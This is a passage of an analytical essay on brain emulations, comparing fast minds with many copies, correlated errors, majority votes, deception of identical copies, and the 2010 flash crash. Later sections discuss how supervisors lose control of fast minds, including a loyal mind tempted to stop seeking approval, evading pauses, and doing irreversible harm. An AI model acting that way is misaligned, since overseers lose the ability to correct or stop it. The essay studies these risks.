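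Without merging, the copies have to write down what they have learned. If each of 1,000 copies writes a report that takes an hour to read, one reader at ordinary speed needs half a working year to read them all. A reader at k = 1,000 could do it in under five hours of outside time, including her nights and weekends. Hanson expects managers to run fast partly for this reason. In one of his examples, a company has 256 workers in teams of four, with 64 team leaders. Three more layers of management above them would need 16, 4 and 1 people. He replaces these 21 managers with one boss at k = 21, who uses the same amount of computing and talks to all the team leaders herself.

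One critic asked why the company doesn't run everyone fast. Sixteen workers, four team leaders and one boss, all at k = 16, would do about the same work, with far fewer people to coordinate and less memory to pay for. The objection is good unless the job needs 256 different sets of skills, as translating a book into 256 languages might, or makes the workers wait for slow machinery and customers.

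### A proof and a literature survey

Suppose the woman is a mathematician whose operators want a proof that needs ten subjective years of thought. Eight of those years go to a chain of ideas in which each depends on the one before, and the other two go to separate cases that anyone can check. At k = 1,000 she finishes in under four days. A thousand copies at ordinary speed can divide the cases among themselves and check them in less than a day, but they still need eight years for the chain.

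The result is different if the proof depends on happening to try the right approach. If each subjective year is again an independent one-in-a-thousand chance, 1,000 copies have the same 63% chance of finding the proof within an outside year as one woman at k = 1,000. The copies are the better choice because nobody has to spend up to a thousand subjective years on a proof she may never find. This assumes that the copies try different approaches, which people with the same training and habits may not do.

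The literature survey covers 100,000 papers that take half an hour each, or 50,000 hours of reading. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 25 subjective years. The fast woman finishes in about nine outside days. The copies take the same time, reading 100 papers each.

The copies then have to combine their findings. If each writes a summary that takes 15 minutes to read, an editor at ordinary speed needs 250 hours, or about 46 more days. The copies could instead combine the summaries in groups of ten and repeat this until one remains. That would take a few days but lose detail at every stage. Or the operators could run the editor at k = 1,000, and she would finish reading in a little over an hour.

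| Task | One woman at k = 1,000 | 1,000 copies at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof with an eight-year chain | under 4 days | about 8 years |
| 63% chance of a proof by independent attempts | 1 year | 1 year |
| Reading 100,000 papers | 9 days | 9 days |
| One editor reading all the summaries | not needed | 46 days, or about an hour at k = 1,000 |

The two surveys would differ more than the table suggests. Some of the most useful results of a survey come from noticing that one paper answers a question in another. The 100,000 papers form about five billion pairs, and if 1,000 copies divide the papers among themselves, a single copy will read both papers in only about one pair in a thousand. The fast woman reads both papers of every pair, but perhaps 20 years apart, and she may have forgotten the first when she reads the second. If the copies sort the papers by subject, they will catch most of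 the connections within a subject but miss many of those between subjects.

### Would copies trust and obey one another?

Hanson calls all the copies of one original person a clan, and *The Age of Em* predicts that the 1,000 most productive clans would earn most of the wages. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, he said that most emulations would be copies of the few hundred most productive people, since an employer who can copy the best workers has little use for anyone else. He expects these emulations to run at about 1,000 times the speed of a brain (k = 1,000). He also expects the economy to double roughly every month. At that speed, a worker would experience about 80 years in a month and could complete a career before the job changed.

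Hanson thinks clan members would trust one another more than families or identical twins do now. He expects them to borrow money, negotiate wages and take legal responsibility as a group, and their clan to try to keep them from arguing or competing. Nancy Segal and Scott Hershberger found in 1999 that identical twins cooperated more often than fraternal twins in a game where each could gain by betraying the other, though far from always. A copy shares the original's memories as well as her genes, so the effect might be stronger, at least at first. Even so, Hanson expects work teams to mix people with different ways of thinking, and he thinks favouritism within clans would be a serious problem for everyone else.

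Shulman argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Deleting a copy that doesn't mind requires no payment, persuasion or guards, and immediately frees its hardware for a fresh copy. If wages fell to about the cost of hardware, even a small advantage of this kind could price ordinary emulations out of the market.

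Shulman gives several reasons why a person might accept deletion. She might think it enough that another copy with her memories and character survives. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that he cites, more than a third believed or leaned towards believing that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact replica elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought she dies. Or she might care enough about a cause to accept deletion, as a soldier might accept death. Her operators could test her loyalty by staging situations and watching her simulated brain, then delete each copy before its values could change.

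Hanson isn't convinced, and notes in his reply that families and small teams share values far more than nations do, which suggests that shared values are hard to maintain in large groups. He thinks property and contracts could achieve most of what Shulman wants. For example, an emulation could agree before it is copied that each copy will start with a certain sum and end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. He also argues that evolution has already adapted people to work in loyal teams, so making them more devoted would probably reduce something else, such as mental agility.

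The economist Bryan Caplan, in a 2016 critique of Hanson's book for Econlib, asks why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. They probably would for routine work. But someone who never complains may also be slow to say that a proof is wrong, so the most obedient candidate may be a poor choice for research.

Copies with the same values can still want different things. If the woman wants above all to go on living, each of her copies wants that for herself, so they conflict when only one can keep the hardware. Shulman answers that a woman who is about to become two people, and cares equally about both, would want each to care about the other. That gives her a reason to train herself in advance, but the training might not work.

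Copies may also find it awkward to manage one another. People often accept a manager because she has more experience or a different skill, and a fresh copy has neither advantage over the others, though she does know exactly how they avoid work they dislike. Copies could also settle some disputes in a way that people can't. Hanson imagines a "safe", a sealed computer in which temporary copies of both sides look at secret evidence and send out a single yes or no. One side could use it to show that the other would agree if it knew the secret, without revealing the secret.

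Superorganisms suit the literature survey better than the proof. A copy can read 100 papers, write a summary and be shut down within two weeks, before her loyalties have changed much. For the proof, one copy has to follow a chain of ideas for eight years, long enough to change a great deal, and no test on the first day can show whether she will still want to finish it.

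## What happens when every copy has the same skills and the same flaws?

Suppose the woman in the thought experiment is a gifted physicist, and her operators make a thousand copies of her. That gives them as many researchers as a university, but at first every copy knows exactly what she knows. If she can't read Chinese or tell when a tissue sample has gone bad, none of the copies can either. Copying her adds hours of work but no knowledge, whereas a thousand different physicists would each have learned some things the others hadn't.

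The operators can fill a gap in skills by having a copy study. Since a fast copy can train for ten subjective years in a few outside days, fifty copies could learn fifty subjects in that time, using 500 subjective years of computing. Their combined expertise would then be much closer to a university's. This works best for subjects that people can learn from books and problem sets. A copy training as a surgeon needs patients, who still heal at normal speed. All fifty copies also have the same aptitudes, so if she has a poor ear for languages, every one of them does. And she will only send copies to fill the gaps she notices.

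Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* lists copying and the transfer of skills between minds as possible advantages. If engineers could transfer a skill from one copy to the rest, only one copy would have to learn it, but this looks about as hard as merging copies. The same survey counts biases and faulty rules of thumb among the handicaps of human minds, and a faithful copy of a person would keep them.

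Some talents may not come from study. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* discusses a scheme from AI safety in which a person answers a question with help from copies of herself, who can consult further copies, and so on without limit. It considers whether the copies together could match the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. In 2011 and 2012, almost a century after his death, researchers were still finding that passing comments in his writings were deep results. If each copy works for only a day, none has time to become fluent in calculus. Longer lives would give them time to learn it, but a thousand well-trained copies of an ordinary mathematician might still never think of Ramanujan's formulas.

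The copies also start with the same mistaken beliefs. Robert Millikan's 1913 value for the charge of the electron was about 0.6% too low, largely because he used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. A thousand copies of Millikan repeating the experiment with that figure would have agreed closely on the wrong answer. Physicists found the mistake only after a different method, using X-rays, gave a higher value around 1930.

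### What averaging can and can't remove

Copies will make some of their mistakes independently. One may misread a dial or have a bad morning, and averaging many copies' estimates cancels out such errors. The more closely the copies' errors agree, the less averaging helps.

Suppose n judges estimate the same quantity. Each judge's error averages zero over many questions and has variance s², the average squared error. Any two judges' errors have correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The variance of the sum of the errors has n terms of s², one for each judge, and n(n − 1) terms of r × s², one for each ordered pair of judges. The average is the sum divided by n, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by n²:

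(n × s² + n(n − 1) × r × s²) / n² = s² × (r + (1 − r)/n).

As n grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero but r stays the same, so adding judges can never bring the error variance below r × s².

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, expressed this kind of limit as a number of independent judges. N independent judges have an error variance of s²/N, and setting that equal to the result above gives

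N = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

| Correlation r between errors | 10 judges are worth | 1,000 judges are worth | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the correlation between the copies' errors is r = 0.6, a thousand copies do about as well as 1.7 independent judges of the same ability, and the first ten copies provide nearly all of the benefit. At r = 1, copies beyond the first add nothing.

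Even strangers in the same profession tend to think alike. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many advertising pages it would sell. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These correlations are between forecasts, but the formula uses the correlation between errors, which may be lower because two excellent forecasters will agree when both are close to the truth.

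Broomell and Budescu also model why judges agree. Each judge adds up several weighted clues, with some random error. Judges agree more when the clues point the same way and when they weight the clues alike, and less when their random errors are larger. Copies who have just separated would use identical weights. If they also see the same clues, the correlation between their opinions is 1/(1 + d), where d is the variance of the random error divided by the variance of the opinion they would give without it. If d is 0.25, the correlation is 0.8. A steadier thinker has a smaller d, so her copies gain less from averaging their opinions.

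### Asking one person twice

Nobody can yet measure r for copies of a person. The nearest evidence comes from asking one person the same question more than once. In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people eight factual questions over the internet, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked for a second guess without warning. Half gave it immediately and half three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. An immediate second guess was worth about a tenth as much as another person's guess, and a guess after three weeks about a third as much.

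van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, tested this on a much larger scale. In the last weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, a Dutch casino chain invited visitors to guess how many objects were in a giant champagne glass, with €100,000 for the closest guess. The researchers obtained all 1.2 million guesses. About 60,000 players a year guessed more than once. On the researchers' scale, which squares the errors after taking logarithms, the first guesses in 2013 had an average error of 3.12 and the second guesses 2.73, while the average of the two had 2.47.

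Guesses from different people helped far more. Averaging ten guesses from one player was less accurate than averaging one guess each from two players. By extrapolation, even an unlimited number of guesses from one player would be worth only as much as one guess each from 1.6 to 2.1 people. Part of that gain came from players improving as they went. When van Dolder and van den Assem removed this effect by averaging the guesses in random order, the limit fell to about 1.5 people.

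They explain the result by splitting each error into three parts: a bias that everyone shares, the player's own bias, and random noise that changes from guess to guess. Averaging one player's guesses removes only the noise. The variance of the personal biases was about twice that of the noise, so the errors in two guesses by one player have a correlation of 2/3 if we measure them from the crowd's average. Putting r = 2/3 into the formula gives the same limit of 1.5 judges.

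Averaging the crowd's guesses did not remove their shared bias. The typical guess was 19% too low in 2013, 32% too low in 2014 and 86% too high in 2015. The formula omits this bias because it assumes that errors average zero. A thousand copies of the woman would have both the shared bias and her own.

A player who guesses again usually remembers the first guess and stays close to it. Copies could do better, because a copy who separated from the others before she saw the glass has no earlier guess to remember. In the casino data, the correlation between a player's first two guesses fell from above 0.8 when they were close together to about 0.5 when they were several weeks apart, probably because people forget. Averaging the two guesses cut the squared error by 16 to 18% when they were close together and by about 30% when they were weeks apart. But players chose when to guess, and other evidence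 on waiting is unclear. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) repeated Vul and Pashler's experiment. Van Dolder and van den Assem report that it found no benefit from delay, while Fiechter and Kornell (2021) cite it as confirming one.

Copies could also do worse. A digital machine that starts from the same saved state and receives the same input produces the same output every time, unless its engineers add randomness. A thousand copies shown the same picture at the same simulated instant would all make the same guess, and r would be exactly 1. A living brain is never in precisely the same state twice. Counting pearls also depends mostly on eyesight and a little geometry, and Van Dolder and Van den Assem expect personal bias to matter more in questions that draw on more of a person's background, as most questions for a physicist do.

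### Majority votes

The copies could vote on yes-or-no questions. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if each voter is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of eleven 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. With 1,001 voters, the chance of a wrong result is less than one in a billion.

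Copies make correlated errors because the same questions mislead all of them. Suppose the uploaded woman's training helps on 70% of questions, and each copy has an 80% chance of getting those right. On the other 30%, her training misleads her, and each copy has a 20% chance. A single copy is then right 62% of the time. A majority vote of 1,001 copies is almost always right on the first kind of question and almost always wrong on the second, so it is right 70% of the time, and adding more copies can't improve on that.

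The operators can't tell from the size of the majority whether the copies are right, because around 800 of them agree either way.

Voting can even reduce accuracy. Suppose each copy has a 90% chance of answering correctly on 40% of the questions and a 45% chance on the rest. One copy is then right 63% of the time, but a majority vote of 1,001 copies is right only about 40% of the time, because on the harder questions the vote turns a slight tendency to be wrong into near certainty. Operators who see a clear majority among a thousand copies should therefore trust it about as much as the uploaded person's considered opinion, which they could have learned from a handful of copies.

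### Does diversity beat ability?

In 2004 the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page used a theorem and a computer simulation to argue that a varied group of problem solvers can beat a group of the best ones. The mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked both in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*. One of her objections is that employers can't clone their staff, but they could copy uploaded minds.

The theorem concerns solvers who search for the best of many answers. Each solver sometimes stops short of it, but wherever one stops short, another can find an improvement. Thompson explains the proof with six solvers and a die that picks among them. A team chosen by fifty throws will almost certainly include all six solvers, who together always reach the best answer. The fifty best solvers from a pool chosen by 10,000 throws will almost certainly all be copies of the single best solver, so they get stuck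 wherever it does. Thompson objects that this follows immediately from the assumptions and has nothing to do with hiring, since real applicants don't come in unlimited copies.

An employer who hires the fifty best emulations from a market full of copies may well end up with fifty of the same person. But the proof also assumes that copies working together do no better than one alone, which Thompson calls artificial. She says ten copies of a computer program told to paint a house would all paint the same wall, while ten people probably wouldn't. Copies of the woman would be somewhere in between. They might all walk up to the same wall first, but they would notice and divide up the rest of the house. On the first day, though, none of them would know a method that the woman herself doesn't.

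In the simulation, 2,000 random values lie in a ring. Each solver has three step sizes between 1 and 20. It checks the values that many places ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher one, and stops when none of its steps leads higher. Of the 6,840 such solvers, a team of ten chosen at random beat a team of the ten that did best alone. Thompson repeated the simulation and got the same result. Her lists of solvers suggest why. The ten best use only ten different step sizes, because they are good in similar ways, while her example of a random team uses nineteen. When stuck, that random team can check nineteen places for a higher value and the ten best can check ten, while ten copies of the best solver could check only three.

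Thompson credits randomness instead. When she chose teams to be as diverse as possible, they did worse than a typical random team. But she used Hong and Page's measure of diversity, which compares step sizes in order, so a solver with steps 1, 2, 3 and one with steps 3, 1, 2 count as completely different. A team could get the top diversity score with only a few step sizes, so her test doesn't show that a wider range of methods is useless. A reply, *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), calls most of her criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant but accepts that her discussion of randomness is valuable.

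She is right that the simulation proves little about people. She also points out that a solver who checked all 2,000 places would beat every team. One very fast mind could do something like that whenever the list of possibilities is short enough, and then it would need no colleagues with other methods.

How much variety matters depends on the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that earlier research found variety more important than individual ability when people estimate quantities, and ability more important in hard technical or mathematical problems. This makes sense because every person's error affects an average, while a group trying to prove a theorem needs only one correct proof. Copies of a gifted physicist are therefore better suited to deriving equations than to forecasting which of several expensive experiments will produce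 useful results.

### One lie that works on everyone

Shared weaknesses also help an attacker. Suppose a bank requires five people to approve any large payment, and a certain false story would fool one person in a hundred. If the five are strangers who judge the story separately, the chance that it fools all of them is one in ten billion. If they are fresh copies of one woman and hear the same story in the same circumstances, the chance is one in a hundred, so the other four approvals add no protection.

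An attacker who steals a copy can improve those odds by rehearsing. He starts the stolen copy from a saved state, has an accomplice who runs at her speed tell her a story, and resets her if she becomes suspicious, which a swindler can't do to an ordinary person. At k = 1,000 a ten-minute conversation takes 0.6 seconds, so he could try 144,000 stories in a day. He could then use one that works on every copy that is still similar enough.

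Computer security researchers have long studied a similar problem called software monoculture, in which most of the world's machines run the same program. In January 2003 a worm called Slammer exploited one flaw in Microsoft's database software. David Moore and colleagues calculated that it infected more than 90% of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes. Later that year Dan Geer and other security researchers argued that Microsoft's dominance had itself become a danger, comparing it to a farmer's reliance on a single crop. This kind of failure can also happen without an attacker, as it did in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

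Uniformity also helps defenders. Microsoft had published a repair for the Slammer flaw six months before the worm spread, and the same repair would have protected every machine whose owner installed it. If one copy realizes that a story is false, she can warn the others, and they are likely to believe her. But the warning has to reach every copy, including any that the operators later restart from an old save.

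Software engineers have also learned to make identical programs differ. Most operating systems now load the parts of a program at random places in memory, so an attack that depends on their location often fails on the next machine. This would protect the software that runs an emulation, but it wouldn't make the woman harder to deceive, because moving her data around in memory doesn't change how she thinks.

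### Making the copies less alike

The operators could train copies differently before asking for their opinions. One could spend ten subjective years in experimental physics, another in statistics and a third in the history of failed theories. They would bring different knowledge to a problem and make different mistakes. But they would all start with the same brain and the same education, so a habit such as trusting elegant equations too much could survive in every copy.

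Giving the copies different information is easier. If each reads a different tenth of the evidence before they compare notes, a misleading paper read early can't sway them all. This makes them less likely to share errors that come from the evidence, but not errors that come from how she interprets it. Each copy is also less well informed, so the operators benefit only if they combine the copies' opinions carefully. A single fast copy who read everything with an open mind might do as well.

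Asking a person to think differently can also help. In a 2009 experiment, Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig had people estimate the dates of historical events, then assume their first answer was wrong, look for reasons, and estimate again. Averaging the two answers improved accuracy more than it did when people simply guessed twice. Operators could give each copy a different starting assumption, although each copy can only find reasons in what she already knows.

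A related remedy is to appoint some copies as critics. An experiment by Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues (2016) suggests that a copy might reject even arguments she would have made herself. Participants solved reasoning problems and explained their answers, then evaluated explanations that supposedly came from other people. One of these was secretly their own. Of the participants who didn't notice, more than half rejected their own argument, and they did so more often when it was wrong. A copy might be a good critic of another copy's work if she believed a stranger had written it, so her operators should perhaps hide who wrote it.

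Critics of this kind will catch slips, gaps in an argument and conclusions that go beyond the evidence, but they are much less likely to catch an error that rests on a belief they all share. Playing the critic may also work less well than sincerely disagreeing, which copies who have just separated rarely do. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that groups produced more and better ideas when one member truly held a different view than when someone merely argued for it.

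The most reliable remedy is to copy several people. Suppose the operators have hardware for 1,000 emulations and divide it equally among copies of m people. Let the errors of two copies of the same person have correlation 2/3, as in the casino data, and the errors of copies of different people have correlation c. The variance of the average error is then

s² × (c + (2/3 − c)/m + (1/3)/1,000).

| People copied (m) | Copies of each | Worth in independent judges if c = 0 | Worth if c = 0.2 |
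|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 500 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 100 | 15 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 143 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 5.0 |

If different people made errors independently, the operators should scan as many people as they can. If their errors are even modestly correlated, the first ten people bring most of the benefit. Each of the ten needs separate training, but the total is manageable. Ten years of training for each comes to 100 subjective years, or about five weeks per emulation when spread over a thousand emulations.

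Different people still share errors, partly because the same parts of a problem are hard for everyone. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities separately write 27 programs to the same specification, then ran each program on a million test cases. The programs were very reliable, but on 1,255 of the tests at least two failed together, far more than if their errors had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed. Copying several people instead of one reduces shared error, but choosing five different people isn't enough to get five independent checks.

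### Whom to copy

An employer buying a single scan would want the best person available. That choice is reasonable for work that produces proofs or programs, but the best individual may be the wrong person to copy a thousand times if the work is making forecasts and judgements.

A formula by Robin Hogarth, which Broomell and Budescu reproduce, shows how this can happen. Let v be the correlation between one judge's opinions and the truth, and let c now be the correlation between the opinions of two judges. The average opinion of n judges then has a correlation with the truth of

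√n × v / √(1 + (n − 1) × c).

In an invented example, a star forecaster has v = 0.7, and her copies' opinions have a correlation of 0.8. Together, a thousand copies of her reach 0.78. Ten different people with v = 0.6, whose opinions have a correlation of only 0.4, together reach 0.88. An employer who ranks candidates one at a time could lose that much accuracy by choosing the copies.

Employers may also fail to identify the best person to copy. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) reviews research showing that people often take confidence or talkativeness for expertise. A company that copied an overconfident analyst could have the same problem in every department instead of just one. A long record of checked predictions would be a better guide than an interview.

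Over time, selection may decide which uploads become common, rather than the employer. Hanson's essay *If Uploads Come First* (1994) argues that fast, cheap copying would bring back Darwinian selection, and that uploads who value life even when it is hard or short would become the most common. People willing to make many copies of themselves would then outnumber those who aren't, whatever the quality of their judgement. *Great minds think different*, a paper about gene editing, raises a milder form of this worry, citing Hong and Page to argue that a varied group often solves complex problems better than an equal number of very bright people who see the world alike. Children whose parents all chose the same traits would still differ in many other ways, whereas copies start out identical.

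## How would fast minds and people at ordinary speed deal with each other?

Whoever the operators copy, the people responsible for the copies' work will mostly live at ordinary speed. At k = 8,766, the woman in the thought experiment lives a subjective year every outside hour, and at about 526,000 she lives one every outside minute. At the lower speed, if her supervisor leaves at six in the evening and returns at eight the next morning, she will have worked alone for 14 subjective years.

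He can't catch up by reading. If she writes one page per subjective day, she produces 365 pages an hour, and at two minutes a page he needs about twelve hours to read each hour's output. A summary would be shorter, but she would decide what went into it. He could insist on approving each important step in advance, but then everyone who wanted the work sooner would press him to approve faster. Sandberg describes drone pilots in a similar position. As the rest of the system speeds up, the pilot becomes its slowest part, and takes the blame both for poor performance and for morally questionable actions.

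### Control and goals

Sandberg worries about two gaps in speed. One, which he calls a cybernetic gap, is between a process and whatever should control it. If the woman runs k times as fast as a brain, and her supervisor needs an outside time d to notice a problem and stop her, she can work for a further k × d of subjective time. At k = 8,766, a ten-minute delay gives her two more subjective months.

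An ethical gap lies between a process and the human world that sets its goals. A fast enough automatic monitor might close the first gap but leave this one open, because it could hold her perfectly to instructions that no longer made sense. People need time to work out what they want from something new. Sandberg points out that human institutions have layers that change at different speeds, with constitutions changing more slowly than laws, and laws more slowly than policies and fashions. If one layer can no longer keep up with the next, nobody has meaningful control. At k = 1,000, voters who choose a government every four years would give her new instructions every 4,000 subjective years.

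He also describes a problem he calls asynchrony, in which the parts of a system are too far out of step to act together. An empire can't hold a province if rebels can raise an army before the capital hears of the revolt and sends troops. Empires coped by giving power to local governors. If thinking speeds up and communication doesn't, the capital can control fewer provinces, and those it slows down have a reason to break away. The woman would be in the same position as these provinces, because even if she were entirely loyal, waiting two months for every ten-minute approval would tempt her to stop asking.

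Speed can also become a form of inequality. Sandberg cites a claim that a one-millisecond advantage in finance is worth hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. When the fastest competitor takes everything, speed matters more than accuracy. In October 2013 the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur War of 40 years before, and the price of oil jumped. A trader who stopped to check would have been too late, and once the price was moving, knowing that the tweet was about a past war was no longer enough to trade on. Those who can't afford speed fall further behind. The slowest participant also sets the pace of any conversation, so fast participants have a reason to leave slow ones out.

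### Fifteen minutes in May 2010

Automated trading is a well-documented case of people losing control of something faster than they were. On 6 May 2010, in what is now called the flash crash, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Staff of the two market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reported on it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), though the commissions took no position on the conclusions. Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the official summary.

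Investors were already nervous about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set it to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The last column of the table gives the length of each stage for a mind at k = 10,000.

| Time | What happened | Subjective length at k = 10,000 |
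|---|---|---|
| 2:32 to 2:41 | The program sells, and high-frequency traders and others buy | 62 days |
| 2:41 to 2:45:13 | High-frequency traders sell too, and the price falls 3% in four minutes | 29 days |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, and the price falls a further 1.7% | 39 hours |
| 2:45:28 to 2:45:33 | The exchange automatically pauses trading | 14 hours |
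| 2:45:33 to about 3:00 | The index recovers, but some single shares trade at a penny or at $100,000 | 100 days |

High-frequency traders are firms whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second and rarely hold much. As they passed contracts back and forth, trading volume rose, so the fund's program sold faster, although hardly any new buyers had arrived. In the 14 seconds before the pause, these firms added only about 200 contracts to their holdings. The company sold all its contracts in 20 minutes, when it had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number.

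A five-second pause was enough to turn the market. The exchange's operator testified to the Senate Banking Committee that the price then rose more than 40 points, about 4%, in three minutes.

Individual shares had a separate crisis. Many firms' systems had stopped automatically so that people could assess what was happening. They had to judge whether their data was wrong, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Some traded by hand but could follow only a few shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Others withdrew, and sell orders were then filled at placeholder prices at which nobody had expected to trade. That evening the exchanges and the industry's regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades.

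CFTC commissioner Chilton wrote in his statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined every trade in the futures contract that day and found that high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the previous three days. In an earlier version, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders didn't cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of everyone else, at a cost to all slower traders. Sandberg has a category for this kind of failure, in which each part works as intended but the system as a whole malfunctions.

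### What the crash can't tell us about a fast mind

The programs that crashed the market reacted quickly but didn't think. The woman at k = 10,000 would have had 39 subjective hours to think during the worst 14 seconds, and she would surely have noticed that the buyers had gone. In that respect, a fast mind in charge of the sale might have been safer.

In other respects she would be harder to control. The pause stopped trades, but Kirilenko and colleagues explain that traders could still place, change and cancel orders while it lasted, and people came back with better prices. A mind at k = 10,000 would get 14 hours to plan its next move, so a pause meant to help slower people would have to stop the mind itself. No trading program tried to get round the exchange's rules, but a person with a motive and plenty of time might. The exchanges could also cancel the worst trades afterwards, whereas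 she could do harm that nobody can reverse, such as leaking a secret or wrecking a machine.

The rules that followed show how slowly people adjust. In June 2010, about five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved a circuit breaker for individual shares. It applied when a price moved by 10% or more in five minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Approves Circuit Breaker Revamp*. A single mistaken trade could set it off, as Cooley's *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility* explains, so the exchanges designed a replacement. The replacement blocks trades outside a moving band, usually 5% or 10% above or below the recent price, and pauses trading in the share for five minutes if it can't return to the band within 15 seconds.

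The bands came into use in April 2013. On 24 August 2015 they caused shares to pause, reopen at poor prices and pause again, and the exchanges changed the reopening procedure in 2017. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) made the system permanent. It cites evidence from the SEC's own economists that the bands reduced brief extreme price swings compared with the first breakers, though the result depended on the method. For a mind running at k = 1,000, the subjective wait would have been about a century for the first breaker and almost 9,000 years for the permanent version.

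A breaker also stops only what its designers thought of. For example, the bands for shares did not stop a similar sudden swing in US government bonds in October 2014. Sandberg warns that a breaker needs to measure something that is present whenever there is danger and absent otherwise, or it will raise false alarms and miss real dangers.

### A society sorted by speed

Hanson expects fast minds to deal mostly with each other. He argues on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that emulations who talk often will want to run at similar speeds, so speeds will cluster at a few common values. Those who work with biological humans will stay near k = 1. Speeds could differ enormously between clusters. Grace notes that some emulations would live whole lives while others were starting a single thought.

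He expects the fast groups to have higher status. The faster side in a negotiation can think longer between sentences, so organisations will give their leaders more speed. Fast emulations will also tend to be richer, because they produce more per outside hour. In the most extreme version, one very fast boss owns much of a firm and meets all its front-line managers, who run at her speed for the meeting. They let her read their feelings directly from their hardware while she hides her own. Slow emulations would also be closer to death in a sense. If the era lasted two outside years, an emulation running at a millionth of human speed would experience about a minute of it.

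*The Age of Em* predicts that emulations would see biological humans as lower status, partly because humans would be much worse at most jobs. Humans would retire and live on investments. If the economy doubled every month, a $10,000 investment that kept pace would grow to about $41 million in a year.

Minds would probably cluster by speed because waiting is a nuisance, although a reader of Overcoming Bias suggests that people of different speeds might rely more on messages that don't need an immediate answer, as most offices already do. The link between speed and status is less convincing. Wealth and power bring status now, and people who have them often keep others waiting. Fast minds would have to wait for slow ones, so a slow owner might still have higher status than fast employees, much as a landowner might have higher status than the busy lawyers he employs.

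Hanson predicted that emulations would sleep and take their leisure at high speed to get back to work sooner, which another reader saw as a rat race. Such a worker would at least experience just as much rest, but would lose time with anyone slower.

Caplan (Econlib, 2016) objects that Hanson writes too little about biological humans, who still think at ordinary speed. He estimates that they get about 2% of the book, and says an author who was truly neutral about whether emulations are conscious would have given them half. Hanson replied that very little happens to humans in the period the book describes. Caplan, again in Econlib, calls this bizarre because, on Hanson's account, humans become fabulously rich people of leisure almost overnight. He asks how that would affect their happiness, families and politics.

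Their wealth also depends on fast minds continuing to respect property claims. For a person to live off investments for ten years, a society at k = 1,000 would have to honour old claims for 10,000 years of its own history. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* notes that conflict between fast and slow emulations is one way Hanson's society could become unstable, and humans would be slower than nearly all the emulations.

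### Would emulation be dangerous?

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that the risk depends heavily on whether owners can keep control of their computers. Emulation looks comparatively safe if processor time is hard to steal, but easy theft would make it more likely to upset the balance of power between countries. A thief who took over a data centre could run as many minds as it had room for, as fast as the hardware allowed, regardless of any rule about k.

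They also conclude that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. If the first emulation could barely reach k = 1, people would have years to get used to such minds before the minds became fast. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that memory speed rises 1.6-fold every two years. If memory remained the bottleneck and that trend continued, the number of chips that first ran an emulation at k = 1 could run one at about k = 110 twenty years later. If scanning delays emulation instead, as now seems likely, hardware will keep improving in the meantime and the first emulation could be fast from its first day.

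That is a reasonable argument about hardware, but starting earlier would also leave less time to secure computers and write laws. Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, less firmly, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start.

### People in slow motion

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, recommends slow-motion videos of people to explain differences in speed. He asks viewers to imagine AI systems that decide and act ten million times faster than us, and experience ten million subjective years in each of ours. Even at k = 1,000,000, probably close to the limit for a human-sized mind, a half-second footstep would seem to that mind to last almost six days.

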